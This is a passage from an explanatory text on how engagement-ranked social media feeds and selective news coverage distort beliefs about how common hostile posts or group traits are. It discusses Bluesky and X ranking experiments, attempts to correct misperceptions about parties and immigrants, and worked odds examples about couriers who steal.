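| What the reader counts | Share that is hostile |
|---|---|
| Users | 3% |
| Posts, if everyone else posts once a day | 24% |
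| Posts, if half of the others never post | 38% |

To estimate how many people on the platform are hostile, it is better to count authors than posts, because ten angry posts from one person are evidence about only one person. Even a count of authors misses users who never post. The feed would misrepresent users in these ways even without a ranking algorithm, if the platform showed every post in the order it was written.

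Posting on real platforms is also very uneven. Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, found that a small set of prolific users dominated posting on Bluesky, a social network similar to X. Only about 1% of users were "superposters", which they defined as anyone who posts more than five times in 24 hours.

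Superposters wrote more toxic posts than other users did. But in the two feeds that the researchers ranked by algorithm, superposters' posts also scored higher on average for "constructive" argument, so a prolific user may be someone who writes long, careful threads about policy.

Small groups seem to do most of the reacting to extreme posts, as well as most of the writing. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic posts, or with the moral and emotional posts that most interested the researchers. An algorithm that promotes popular posts therefore relies on the reactions of those small groups.

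### How engagement ranking chooses posts

Researchers who study a commercial platform usually can't control its algorithm. Bluesky lets outsiders build their own feeds, so Brady and colleagues could write an engagement-ranking program that imitates those of X, Facebook and TikTok. It worked roughly like this:

1. Collect every public post as users publish it, and remove spam, hate speech, pornography and anything not in English.
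2. Take the posts that have drawn the most engagement across the platform in the past day and the past week.
3. From these, pick the posts most similar to ones the reader has engaged with before. To measure similarity, the program turns each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar content have similar lists.
4. Put the posts that the reader is most likely to engage with at the top, and show the newer one first if two have the same score.

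An angry reply counts as engagement just as a friendly one does, so a post can become a candidate because it made people furious, even though none of these steps favours hostility directly. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) cite research in which posts that were sensational, moralising, toxic or hostile to the other political side drew more engagement than others.

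A slight advantage in engagement can have a large effect on what people see, because a feed has room for only a tiny fraction of all posts. Suppose engagement scores for hostile and ordinary posts each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and hostile posts score half a point higher on average. A randomly chosen hostile post would outscore a randomly chosen ordinary one only 64% of the time, but hostile posts would make up a much larger share of the top-scoring posts than of all posts.

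| Ordinary posts that reach the feed | Hostile posts that reach the feed | How many times as likely a hostile post is to get in |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 1.4 |
| 16% | 31% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 3.4% | 3.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.8 |

If 6% of all posts are hostile, and about 3.4% of hostile posts reach the feed compared with 1% of ordinary ones, the feed will be about 18% hostile. As more posts compete for each place, the filter favours hostile posts more strongly, even if readers' tastes stay the same. It also favours any other kind of post that gets slightly more reactions than average, including very funny ones.

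In a pilot by Brady and colleagues, a classifier marked 2.9% of 160,046 Bluesky posts from one week in May 2024 as toxic. Among the 250 posts at the top of a feed ranked by likes, the share was 4.3%. Ranking therefore multiplied the odds that a post was toxic by about 1.5, a far weaker filter than German television applied when naming suspects' origins.

### What three Bluesky feeds showed

For the main experiment, Brady and colleagues recruited 2,000 American Bluesky users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. They randomly assigned each person one of three feeds for eight weeks around the November 2024 presidential election. One used engagement ranking, and another showed the newest posts first. The third, which the researchers call "diversified extremity", started from engagement ranking but penalised political posts that were toxic or came from superposters, and promoted constructive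 ones. Participants answered a weekly survey, and the analysis included the 1,475 who took part for long enough.

The penalty for toxicity was mild, at least in the pilot. Each post's score was the natural logarithm of its number of likes, multiplied by

(0.965 × T + 1.02 × C) / (T + C)

where T is the probability that the post is toxic and C the probability that it is constructive. One insult in the researchers' examples had a T of 0.82 and a C of 0.15, while a post arguing for a universal basic income had a T of 0.02 and a C of 0.74. If the insult had 1,000 likes, the argument would need about 730 to rank as high.

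The researchers estimated the base rates by sampling about 100,000 posts a day from the whole platform. According to Kellogg Insight, nearly a quarter of posts were political and 6% were toxic. The chronological feed came close to these rates, while the engagement-ranked feed differed from them more.

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that, compared with the chronological feed, moral outrage and political content increased the most, by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight puts the increase in political posts after the election at 57.3%, so the 80% figure is probably for outrage.

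Most of the excess toxicity came from accounts that the reader didn't follow. At its peak, the toxic share was 15.8% among posts from these accounts and 10.0% among posts from accounts the reader did follow. The algorithm had selected the posts from unfollowed accounts partly because they were popular across the platform.

The redesigned feed showed fewer toxic and political posts than the engagement-ranked one, both before and after the election. Part of this reduction was built in, because the researchers' scoring rule penalised toxic political posts, although Kellogg Insight says that the new algorithm had no instruction to moderate content and merely gave less prominence to the accounts that engagement ranking amplifies. Before the experiment began, a referee had noted that such a comparison "sounds almost like a manipulation check", meaning a test of whether the algorithm works as designed.

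To the researchers' surprise, the redesigned feed showed slightly fewer constructive posts than the engagement-ranked one, although they had designed it to promote such posts. About a tenth of the posts that the classifier marked as constructive also expressed moral outrage, and engagement ranking promoted these. The penalty for superposters had also removed some careful writers along with the angry ones. Selecting against one feature can therefore change the share of another that the designer wanted to keep.

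### What users thought other people were posting

These results concern what people saw. Brady and colleagues had also predicted that people with the engagement-ranked feed would draw mistaken conclusions from it, overestimating the percentages of Bluesky posts that were toxic, political or emotional. Participants estimated these percentages each week, and the researchers compared the answers with the rates in their platform-wide sample.

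An early version of the survey asked about posts "in your Bluesky social network". A referee objected that people might take this to mean the posts in their own feed, and then the correct answer would depend on their feed. The final version asked about posts on Bluesky as a whole, so anyone who answered with the rate in their own feed would be showing selection neglect.

The table gives the average errors before the election. A positive number means that people overestimated the share.

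| Kind of post | Error with the chronological feed | Change in the estimate with the engagement-ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political | +37 points | −3.3 |
| Toxic | +33 points | −3.8 |
| About or favouring Republicans | +44 points | −1.7 (could be chance) |
| About or favouring Democrats | +10 points | −1.4 (could be chance) |
| Emotional | −12 points | −1.1 (could be chance) |

Engagement ranking thus had the opposite of the predicted effect. People in the engagement-ranked group saw more toxic and political posts but gave slightly lower estimates of how common such posts were. After the election, the differences between the two feeds were too small to distinguish from chance. The paper's supplement describes the engagement-ranked group as less accurate before the election, but the group's overestimate was smaller, which means it was more accurate on the researchers' own scale.

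The redesigned feed didn't clearly change these estimates compared with the engagement-ranked feed. People also didn't become more accurate when it removed more of the toxic, political and emotional material. Brady and co-authors told a referee that changes in exposure "did not reliably translate into more accurate social norm perceptions".

The table shows that people whose feed had no engagement ranking thought about 39% of posts were toxic, when the true figure was 6%. The odds implied by their estimate were ten times the true odds. Their feed showed toxic posts at close to the true rate, so its ranking can't have caused the error.

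Part of the gap may arise because people apply the word "toxic" more broadly than the classifier does, even though the survey gave them the classifier's definition, a comment so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it might drive someone out of a discussion. The classifier also produces some odd results, such as marking as toxic an excited, profane post announcing that somebody had made the software Blender easier to use.

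The question about Republicans probably also inflated the error. It covered posts that describe or favour Republicans, so a participant could reasonably have included an attack on Donald Trump. A classifier that sorts posts by political leaning would label the same attack left-leaning.

But wording is unlikely to explain an error this large. Participants may have remembered hostile posts better than dull ones, or formed their opinion of social media on other platforms. Random error also tends to raise people's average guess when the true rate is this low, as it may have done in the survey about smoking and other minority habits.

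The lower estimates under engagement ranking are harder to explain. The topics of the posts may have mattered as well as their number. The most common hashtags in the two algorithmic feeds came from Bluesky's communities of artists and readers, whereas those in the chronological feed were more often political. Someone who keeps seeing tags about books and drawings may think of Bluesky as a place for those topics, even if more of the posts in between are political. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

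The original prediction was better supported in simulated feeds. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments with 7,295 participants in an artificial social network. Engagement ranking filled their feeds with moral and emotional political posts that favoured their own side. Participants came to overestimate how normal it was to post such things, which was linked to a greater intention to post them. A "bridging" algorithm, which aims to promote posts that appeal across political divides, reduced the number of these posts but led participants to underestimate how common some of them were.

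The simulations and Bluesky should differ in this way if people combine new evidence with what they already believe. Someone in an artificial network knows it only through the feed, so a biased feed can have a large effect, whereas active Bluesky users had already seen a great many posts. In the pilot, engagement ranking raised the toxic share by only 1.4 percentage points. Even a user who forgot everything else and took the feed for a fair sample would have raised their estimate by only about that much, which the Bluesky experiment could easily have missed. But the experiment found a clear fall before the election, which prior experience alone can't explain.

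### What users thought other people approved of and felt

A feed can also affect beliefs about what other people find acceptable. Participants rated, on a scale from −50 to 50, how appropriate other Bluesky users would consider it for them to post toxic political content. The researchers compared these ratings with how appropriate participants considered it for others to post such content.

Before the election, people with the chronological feed overestimated others' tolerance by about 2 points, people with the engagement-ranked feed underestimated it by about 3 points, and people with the redesigned feed were almost exactly right. The differences were much the same after the election.

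Brady had expected engagement ranking to make toxicity seem more acceptable. In an interview with Kellogg Insight, Brady suggests that toxic posts often appear alongside people arguing with their authors, so readers see disapproval as well as toxicity. (Northwestern University quotes Brady describing the error the other way round, but the supplement and Kellogg Insight agree that users underestimated how acceptable others found toxic posts.)

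This result depends on the benchmark. People with the engagement-ranked feed also became less tolerant themselves. Before the election, their own ratings were 4.2 points lower than those of people with the chronological feed, and their ratings of other people's tolerance were 5.2 points lower. Comparing each group's beliefs about others with its own opinions would have shown a difference of only about one point between the feeds. A referee had warned at the planning stage that an algorithm might change the norm as well as people's perception of it. If a platform gave everyone the engagement-ranked feed, actual and perceived tolerance might fall together, leaving people's beliefs about each other nearly as accurate as before.

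Participants also rated how their own party felt about the other one, and how the other party felt about theirs. Here, as predicted, people with the engagement-ranked feed thought there was more hostility between the parties, particularly after the election. Kellogg Insight calls this an overestimate, which is plausible, since in the surveys described earlier Americans nearly always placed liberals and conservatives further apart than they were. But the difference between the two groups' ratings doesn't show which group was closer to the truth.

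People could come to believe that the parties are more hostile to each other without changing their estimate of how many posts are toxic. After reading an angry argument, someone may conclude that Democrats and Republicans hate each other and still think that most posts on Bluesky are about something else. The belief about the parties matters more for stereotypes, since people can apply it to the next Republican or Democrat they meet.

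### Effects on people's own attitudes

A feed that makes someone think the parties hate each other may not change that person's own politics. In the Bluesky experiment, participants' views on abortion, immigration, gun control and three other issues became no more or less extreme with one feed than with another. The average difference was under one point on a scale from 0 to 100.

Their behaviour didn't clearly change either, but toxic, moral and political posts drew too few reactions for precise estimates. For most kinds of post, the researchers could rule out only very large changes, such as a fall of well over half or a rise to well over double.

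Two experiments on X did find effects, but on different attitudes. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to use either the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 finished the study. Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed.

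| Posts on X | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 15% | 17% |
| Liberal | 32% | 33% |
| From political activists | 22% | 27% |
| From news organisations | 27% | 11% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42% | 52% |
| Average number of likes | 2,781 | 13,212 |

The algorithm promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones, though liberal posts remained more common in both feeds. It had a larger effect on which kinds of accounts the political posts came from. News organisations' posts outnumbered activists' posts in the chronological feed, but the algorithmic feed had more than twice as many posts from activists as from news organisations. Someone using the algorithmic feed to find out what ordinary conservatives or liberals think would have been learning mostly from activists.

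Among participants who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions. For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed with the chronological feed. They were also about 7 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. But their party identification and their feelings about the two parties did not change. Switching the algorithm off had no clear effect on any of these attitudes.

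By contrast, an experiment that Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025 did change how people felt about the other party. According to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, they used a browser extension and a language model to reorder the posts that 1,256 Democrats and Republicans saw on X during the 2024 campaign. The extension moved posts that expressed hostility between the parties, or opposition to democracy, up or down the feed. Beckwith writes in a summary for the American Association for the Advancement of Science that people's feelings changed within days.

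According to Stray and colleagues, the change was about 2 degrees on a "feeling thermometer", a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Only Piccardi's experiment affected feelings between the parties, perhaps because it targeted hostile posts specifically, whereas Gauthier's participants got everything that X's algorithm promoted.

Stray and colleagues then tested whether redesigned feeds could have such effects over a longer period and on several platforms. Their browser extension altered what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. The sample consisted of 9,386 people, some of whom kept the platforms' usual rankings while the rest had one of five alternatives:

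- move up posts that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning;
- do the same, but also move down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identities;
- replace political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans;
- replace posts about politics and social issues with ones that supporters of both parties would probably find valuable;
- add news from reliable sources with a range of political views.

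The alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by an average of 1.5 degrees. People felt a little warmer towards the other side and a little cooler towards their own. The researchers had chosen ten main outcomes in advance, so one result that passes the usual 5% threshold is not strong evidence by itself. It is more convincing because the estimates for all five alternatives were in the same direction and close to Piccardi's. But only two of the five, adding news and moving hostile posts down, had a clear effect on their own.

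The alternative feeds made participants slightly less hostile but did not change how much support they thought there was for political violence. On Bluesky, engagement ranking changed how hostile people thought the parties were but did not change their own views on political issues. It isn't safe to infer a feed's effect on people's own attitudes from its effect on their beliefs about others, or vice versa.

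Of these experiments, the feed that challenged stereotypes came closest to trying to correct a belief about a group. GPT-4o picked out posts in which liberals took typically conservative positions or sided with conservatives, and the reverse. Stray and colleagues found no clear effect of this feed on hostility between the parties. People who had it reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms, perhaps because posts that contradict one's expectations are unpleasant to read, or because the new posts replaced others from accounts they had chosen to follow. Readers may also have treated the unusual partisans as exceptions and kept the stereotype. The results don't show whether they did, because the researchers measured how people felt about each party, not what share of its supporters they thought held typical views.

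With less hostile feeds, participants spent about 20 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but about 20 seconds more on X. A platform's existing ranking therefore doesn't necessarily keep people there longest. After the election, Bluesky users also said they enjoyed the platform more with the redesigned feed than with the engagement-ranked one.

### How much does ranking matter?

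Some researchers think people blame algorithms for too much. Stray and colleagues cite several papers, including *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation* (2024) by Ceren Budak and others, as evidence that most people seldom see or engage with misleading or untrustworthy material. If so, removing it can't change much for the typical user. Stray and colleagues, who include Budak, therefore designed every alternative feed in their experiment to add or promote useful posts instead of only removing bad ones.

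The best-known sceptical evidence comes from experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Researchers working with Meta, which owns both platforms, replaced the usual feed with a chronological one, limited reshared posts, reduced posts from like-minded sources or removed political advertisements. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes. The chronological feed did change how much political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, so an unchanged feed doesn't explain the lack of effect on attitudes.

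Gauthier and colleagues offer an explanation. On X, people who switched to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative activists. After the experiment, even their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. An algorithm can thus change whom people follow, and posts from those accounts still appear after they turn it off. If something similar happened on Facebook before 2020, switching to a chronological feed would not have undone it.

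The explanation fits the results from X, but it depends on comparing people who had originally chosen different feeds. People who choose a chronological feed may differ in ways the researchers didn't measure, such as how much control they like to have, and so might respond differently to the same posts. X in 2023 also had a different owner from Facebook in 2020, and more political conversation.

The newer experiments weaken the claim that feed algorithms have no political effects, but the effects they found are small. Stray and colleagues compare their effect of 1.5 degrees with the growth in hostility between American parties over about two and a half years, but it is a small movement on a 100-degree scale. The evidence that ranking distorts what people see is much stronger than the evidence that it distorts their beliefs about how common something is. On Bluesky, people's estimates differed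 by a few points between feeds, but were off by about thirty points whichever feed they used.

These experiments may still understate the effects of engagement ranking, because each changed the feeds of only a few thousand people. Participants with a chronological feed on Bluesky had probably spent years on platforms that rank by engagement, and may have formed their picture of social media there. They also read posts by people who had learned what attracts attention on those platforms. If a whole platform stopped rewarding hostility, politicians, journalists and other prominent users might write differently, which would change the first filter as well as the second. Stray and colleagues expect the effects would then be larger, but their experiment could not test this.

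## What corrects a mistaken belief about a group's rate

Readers can't redesign a platform's feed, but they can work out how far a selective source might mislead them. On the local news page, 29% of the couriers from firm A were thieves. A customer who knows that the page favours stories about theft, but not how strongly, can run the formula for a selective source backwards:

true odds = observed odds / strength of the filter

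The filter's strength is the probability that the page features a given thief divided by the probability that it features a given honest courier. The observed odds are 29:71, or about 0.41.

| Strength of the filter | True rate of theft |
|---|---|
| 1 (no preference) | 29% |
| 5 | 7.5% |
| 20 | 2% |
| 50 | 0.8% |

A customer who is confident that the strength lies between 5 and 50 can conclude that between 0.8% and 7.5% of the firm's couriers steal. The range is wide, but even at the top of it, more than nine in ten couriers do not steal.

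A customer who knows nothing about the filter can't narrow the rate down like this. Even a firm where 90% of couriers steal would produce the same page if the editor were 22 times as likely to feature an honest courier as a thief. If the page has named 80 thieves and 196 honest couriers, and the firm employs 10,000 couriers, the counts show only that the rate is between 0.8% and 98%.

One way to measure the filter is to find a group whose true rate is known. Suppose reliable published records show that 0.5% of firm B's couriers steal, and 9% of its couriers who appear on the page are thieves. The filter's strength is then about 20. If the page covers both firms in the same way, firm A's rate is 2%.

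A random sample avoids the problem. If somebody sends test parcels with 400 of firm A's couriers, chosen at random, and eight of them steal, the rate is probably between 1% and 4%. That estimate doesn't depend on what the news page reports. A census, which checks every courier, would also remove the uncertainty due to chance.

### Selection in official figures

Before a crime appears in official arrest figures, somebody usually has to notice and report it, and the police have to record it and find a suspect. If any of these steps is more likely for one group's crimes than another's, the groups' arrest rates can differ even if they commit crimes equally often.

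Suppose 2% of couriers steal at each of two other firms, E and F. Firm E searches its vans every week and catches 60% of its thieves. Firm F waits for customers to complain and catches 15%. If each firm accurately records the thieves it catches, the recorded theft rates will be 1.2% at E and 0.3% at F. Firm E will look four times as bad because it is stricter, even though the same share of couriers steal at both firms.

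The German police figures used earlier to judge news coverage count suspects, so they have the same limitation. If victims were 1.5 times as likely to report an attacker they took to be foreign, foreigners' true rate of violent crime would be about twice that of Germans, not three times.

Victim surveys avoid some of this selection by asking a random sample of people whether anyone has robbed or attacked them, including in incidents they never reported. But the surveys can't count murders, they miss crimes with no direct victim, such as drug dealing, and people whose homes have been burgled often don't know who did it. The surveys are therefore better at showing how much crime there is than who commits it. Researchers can still use them to check arrest figures for crimes in which the victim sees the attacker. If a group makes up about the same share of robbers in victims' descriptions as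 in arrests, biased policing is a less likely explanation for its share of arrests.

### Telling people the correct figure

Even when a good figure exists, people may not know or believe it. Some researchers have told people the right number. Less direct remedies have had mixed results. Enke's on-screen reminder about hidden draws roughly halved selection neglect, and worry about immigration fell around Dresden after the *Sächsische Zeitung* began giving every suspect's origin. However, a redesigned feed did not make Bluesky users' estimates more accurate.

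Ahler and Sood (2017), in *The Parties in our Heads*, asked 1,000 Americans what share of each party's supporters belonged to groups associated with that party. On average, people thought that 38% of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year, when about 2% did, and that 32% of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual, when about 6% were. Across eight such groups, the estimates were 20 percentage points too high on average. Ahler and Sood also report an average overestimate of 342%, but 60% of that comes from the estimates of rich Republicans. For seven of the eight groups, the people who followed political news most closely gave the least accurate estimates.

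In two online experiments, Ahler and Sood then told some participants the true figures for the party they opposed. In the second experiment, the average error fell from 27.7 points to 6.1 by the end of the survey. Attitudes changed much less. In the first experiment, participants who learned the figures said the typical opponent held the most extreme position on a policy 29% of the time, compared with 35% in a control group. They also rated the other party about 6 points warmer on a 100-point scale. In the second, participants who learned the figures were 2.5 points less averse, on a 100-point scale, to such things as a relative marrying a supporter of the other party. The researchers did not follow up with participants, so the experiments don't show how long these changes lasted.

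A third group estimated the shares but did not learn the answers until after giving their opinions. They felt nearly as warm towards the other party as those who had learned the truth, and the difference of 1.5 points could easily be due to chance. Ahler and Sood suggest that having to write down a number makes people notice how implausible their mental picture is. If so, it may help to ask what percentage someone has in mind when they say that Republicans are rich.

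These experiments corrected beliefs about how common a feature is within a group. Most research on immigration has instead corrected beliefs about the size of the immigrant population. We can use the share of Americans who were born abroad to estimate how likely the next American we meet is to be an immigrant, but not to predict what the next immigrant will be like.

In one survey, Americans estimated that immigrants made up 28% of the US population when the true share was 12%, according to an article by the political scientist John Sides for Good Authority. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven experiments over 11 years that gave people the true figure. In one of them, estimates fell by 6 percentage points among people who only read the figure, and by 11 points among those whose guesses the researchers corrected.

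But people's views on immigration did not change consistently. An earlier version by Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2016) describes four experiments in which people said on a five-point scale whether the country should admit more or fewer immigrants. In 2006, people whose guesses were corrected wanted less immigration than those who only guessed, by 0.24 points. In 2008, people who read the true figure wanted more, by 0.29 points. In the combined results of two 2010 surveys, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. People who had overestimated the most did not respond more strongly than others.

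Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal (2020), in *Does Information Change Attitudes Toward Immigrants?*, gave Americans five figures: the numbers of legal and undocumented immigrants, and the shares of immigrants who were unemployed, were in prison or could not speak English. The 1,193 participants in their first experiment had guessed on average that about 24% of immigrants were unemployed, when 6% were, and that immigrants made up about 35% of the population, when they made up 13%.

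The second experiment, with 802 people, included a follow-up survey four weeks later. By then, those who had seen the figures put the immigrant share at 15% on average, down from 22% before the experiment. The table compares their other answers with those of people who had not seen the figures. The differences are in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean more favourable views of immigrants.

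| | Straight afterwards | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about the topics of the five figures | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| General beliefs, such as whether immigrants benefit the country | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Views on immigration policy | 0.06 (could be chance) | 0.12 |

Over 40% of the initial change in beliefs about the topics covered had faded within a month, and Grigorieff and colleagues think the effect could eventually disappear unless someone repeats the information. The two estimates of the effect on policy views are too close to show that it grew.

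The results differed by party. In the two experiments combined, Republicans who saw the figures moved about 0.15 standard deviations towards more favourable policies, while Democrats, who were more favourable to begin with, didn't clearly change. There was less evidence that behaviour changed. In the second experiment, people who had seen the figures gave 36% more to a charity that supports immigrants, but the first experiment found no clear difference. They weren't more likely to sign a petition for more residence permits in either experiment.

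Grigorieff and colleagues also analysed surveys from the United States and twelve other countries in which some people learned only how large the immigrant population was. They were less likely to say there were too many immigrants, but they were no less worried about immigration and did not favour different policies. This suggests that rates within a group matter more to people than its size, although five statistics may simply be more persuasive than one.

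A large test also found that correcting people's estimates of group sizes has little effect on their policy views. In March and April 2025, the polling company YouGov asked 3,906 Americans to estimate the sizes of five groups, including gun owners and transgender people, and then showed half of them the true figures. Seeing the figures barely changed people's views on gun control or on which public bathrooms transgender people should use.

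### Why beliefs change more than attitudes

Hopkins and colleagues suggest that attitudes may cause misperceptions, rather than the reverse. Someone who dislikes immigration and has never thought about how many immigrants there are may guess a high number because it fits the dislike. In that case, correcting the number would not change the dislike.

The evidence on political parties doesn't fit this explanation well. Ahler and Sood found that people's feelings about a group, such as evangelical Christians, had almost no connection with their estimates of its share of a party. The estimates were just as inaccurate when people could earn a bonus for accurate answers. But the bonus mainly rules out deliberate exaggeration, since people who sincerely believe a number that suits their views have no reason to change it for money.

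People may also accept a correction but find another reason to keep the same opinion. Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2025), in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, call this shifting the goalposts. For example, someone who opposed immigration because of crime might learn that immigrants commit less crime than natives, and then object to the cost of schools.

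People may be less misinformed than their answers suggest. Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, analysed 100,170 estimates from 22 countries. They argue that people who are unsure of a proportion move their answer towards what they expect of proportions in general, and so overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones. People make the same errors about how many Americans have a passport or own a washing machine, which prejudice can't explain.

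A simple version of this idea assumes that people weigh their impression of the group against an expected share:

estimated odds = (true odds)^w × (expected odds)^(1 − w)

Here w is the weight people give to their impression, which the formula assumes is correct. If the expected share is 50% (odds of 1) and w is one half, the estimated odds are the square root of the true odds. That weight roughly fits the survey in which Americans put the immigrant share at 28%. The table also applies it to some of Ahler and Sood's groups.

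| | True share | Share the formula predicts | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans who are evangelical | 34% | 42% | 42% |
| Americans born abroad | 12% | 27% | 28% |
| Democrats in a trade union | 11% | 26% | 39% |
| Democrats who are gay, lesbian or bisexual | 6% | 21% | 32% |
| Republicans who earn over $250,000 | 2% | 13% | 38% |

With this weight, the formula accounts for about 60% of the average error across Ahler and Sood's eight groups, but less than a third of the error about rich Republicans. That error is more like those in the representativeness model, where people exaggerate how common distinctive types are. Few Republicans are high earners, but people think of high earnings as distinguishing Republicans from Democrats. Rescaling also explains some underestimates poorly. When people had to divide Republicans by religion so that the shares added up to 100%, they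 thought 12% were non-Christian or had no religion, but the true figure was 19%. Rescaling would normally raise an estimate that low, because it pulls estimates towards the middle.

Some experiments suggest that the error arises before people choose a number. Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, describe experiments in which 45% of the faces shown were black, but participants' average estimate was over 50%. Rescaling estimates towards 50% could not produce an average above 50%. Kardosh and Sklar think that people notice and remember minority faces more, though they accept that rescaling probably contributes too. They also report that people overestimated black faces more than white ones when either made up a quarter of the display, but Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022) dispute the conclusion that social knowledge about minorities adds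 to the error.

Eminente, Olsson and colleagues (2026) found that Americans are more likely to overestimate the number of people of colour in the country than in their own neighbourhood. Uncertainty could explain this, since people know less about the country at first hand, and so could selective news, since they learn more about the country from the media.

If an estimate of 28% partly reflects uncertainty, learning that the answer is 12% can change the number people write down without much changing their impression of the country. We then wouldn't expect a large change in estimates to bring a large change in attitudes. But a corrected rate can still change how someone judges the next member of a group. Employers in the maths-test experiment changed their wage offers after learning the true averages, because the offers depended directly on the scores they expected. Opinions about immigration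 policy also depend on many other beliefs and values.

### Too much suspicion

People can also correct for selection when they shouldn't. In the 2025 survey, YouGov explained to some participants what various percentages meant in numbers of people before asking them to estimate the size of each group. These participants gave lower estimates for nearly every group. Their estimates were more accurate for small groups, such as transgender people, but less accurate for pet owners and car owners, whose numbers people already underestimated. Across the five groups, the average error rose. Similarly, someone who has learned that the news exaggerates crime by minorities might lower every estimate of such crime, even where the news under-reports it, as American television did with black offenders.

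Warnings about uncertainty can also weaken a sound correction. *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025) describes research by Druckman in which correcting people's beliefs about the other party had no effect once the researchers mentioned that survey methods are uncertain or that competing surveys exist. Such warnings apply to almost any survey, but a survey error of a few points doesn't justify keeping a belief that is off by 20 points.

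People who are too suspicious of surveys learn too little from fair ones. Suppose a customer thinks there is an even chance that two delivery firms have different rates of theft. A fair survey would report a difference 90% of the time if there is one, and 5% of the time if there isn't. A rigged survey would report a difference either way. When a survey reports a difference, a customer who is certain that it was fair should be 95% sure that the difference is real. One who thinks there is an even chance that it was rigged should be only 64% sure, and one who assumes that every survey is rigged should still be only 50% sure.

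A more useful question is how strong the selection would have to be to produce a false difference. If firms A and B were equally honest, for example, the selection in favour of theft stories would have to be four times as strong for firm A as for firm B to produce the rates on the news page. That is believable if the editor has a grudge against firm A, but much less so if the editor prints whatever the courts publish and rarely notices which firm a thief worked for.

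Now suppose someone tests 2,000 randomly chosen couriers from each firm and finds 40 thieves at firm A and 10 at firm B. The selection of stories on the news page had no influence on who was tested, and if the firms were equally honest, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in ten thousand such tests. A customer who dismisses the result as biased and sends a valuable parcel with firm A is about four times as likely to have it stolen as with firm B.
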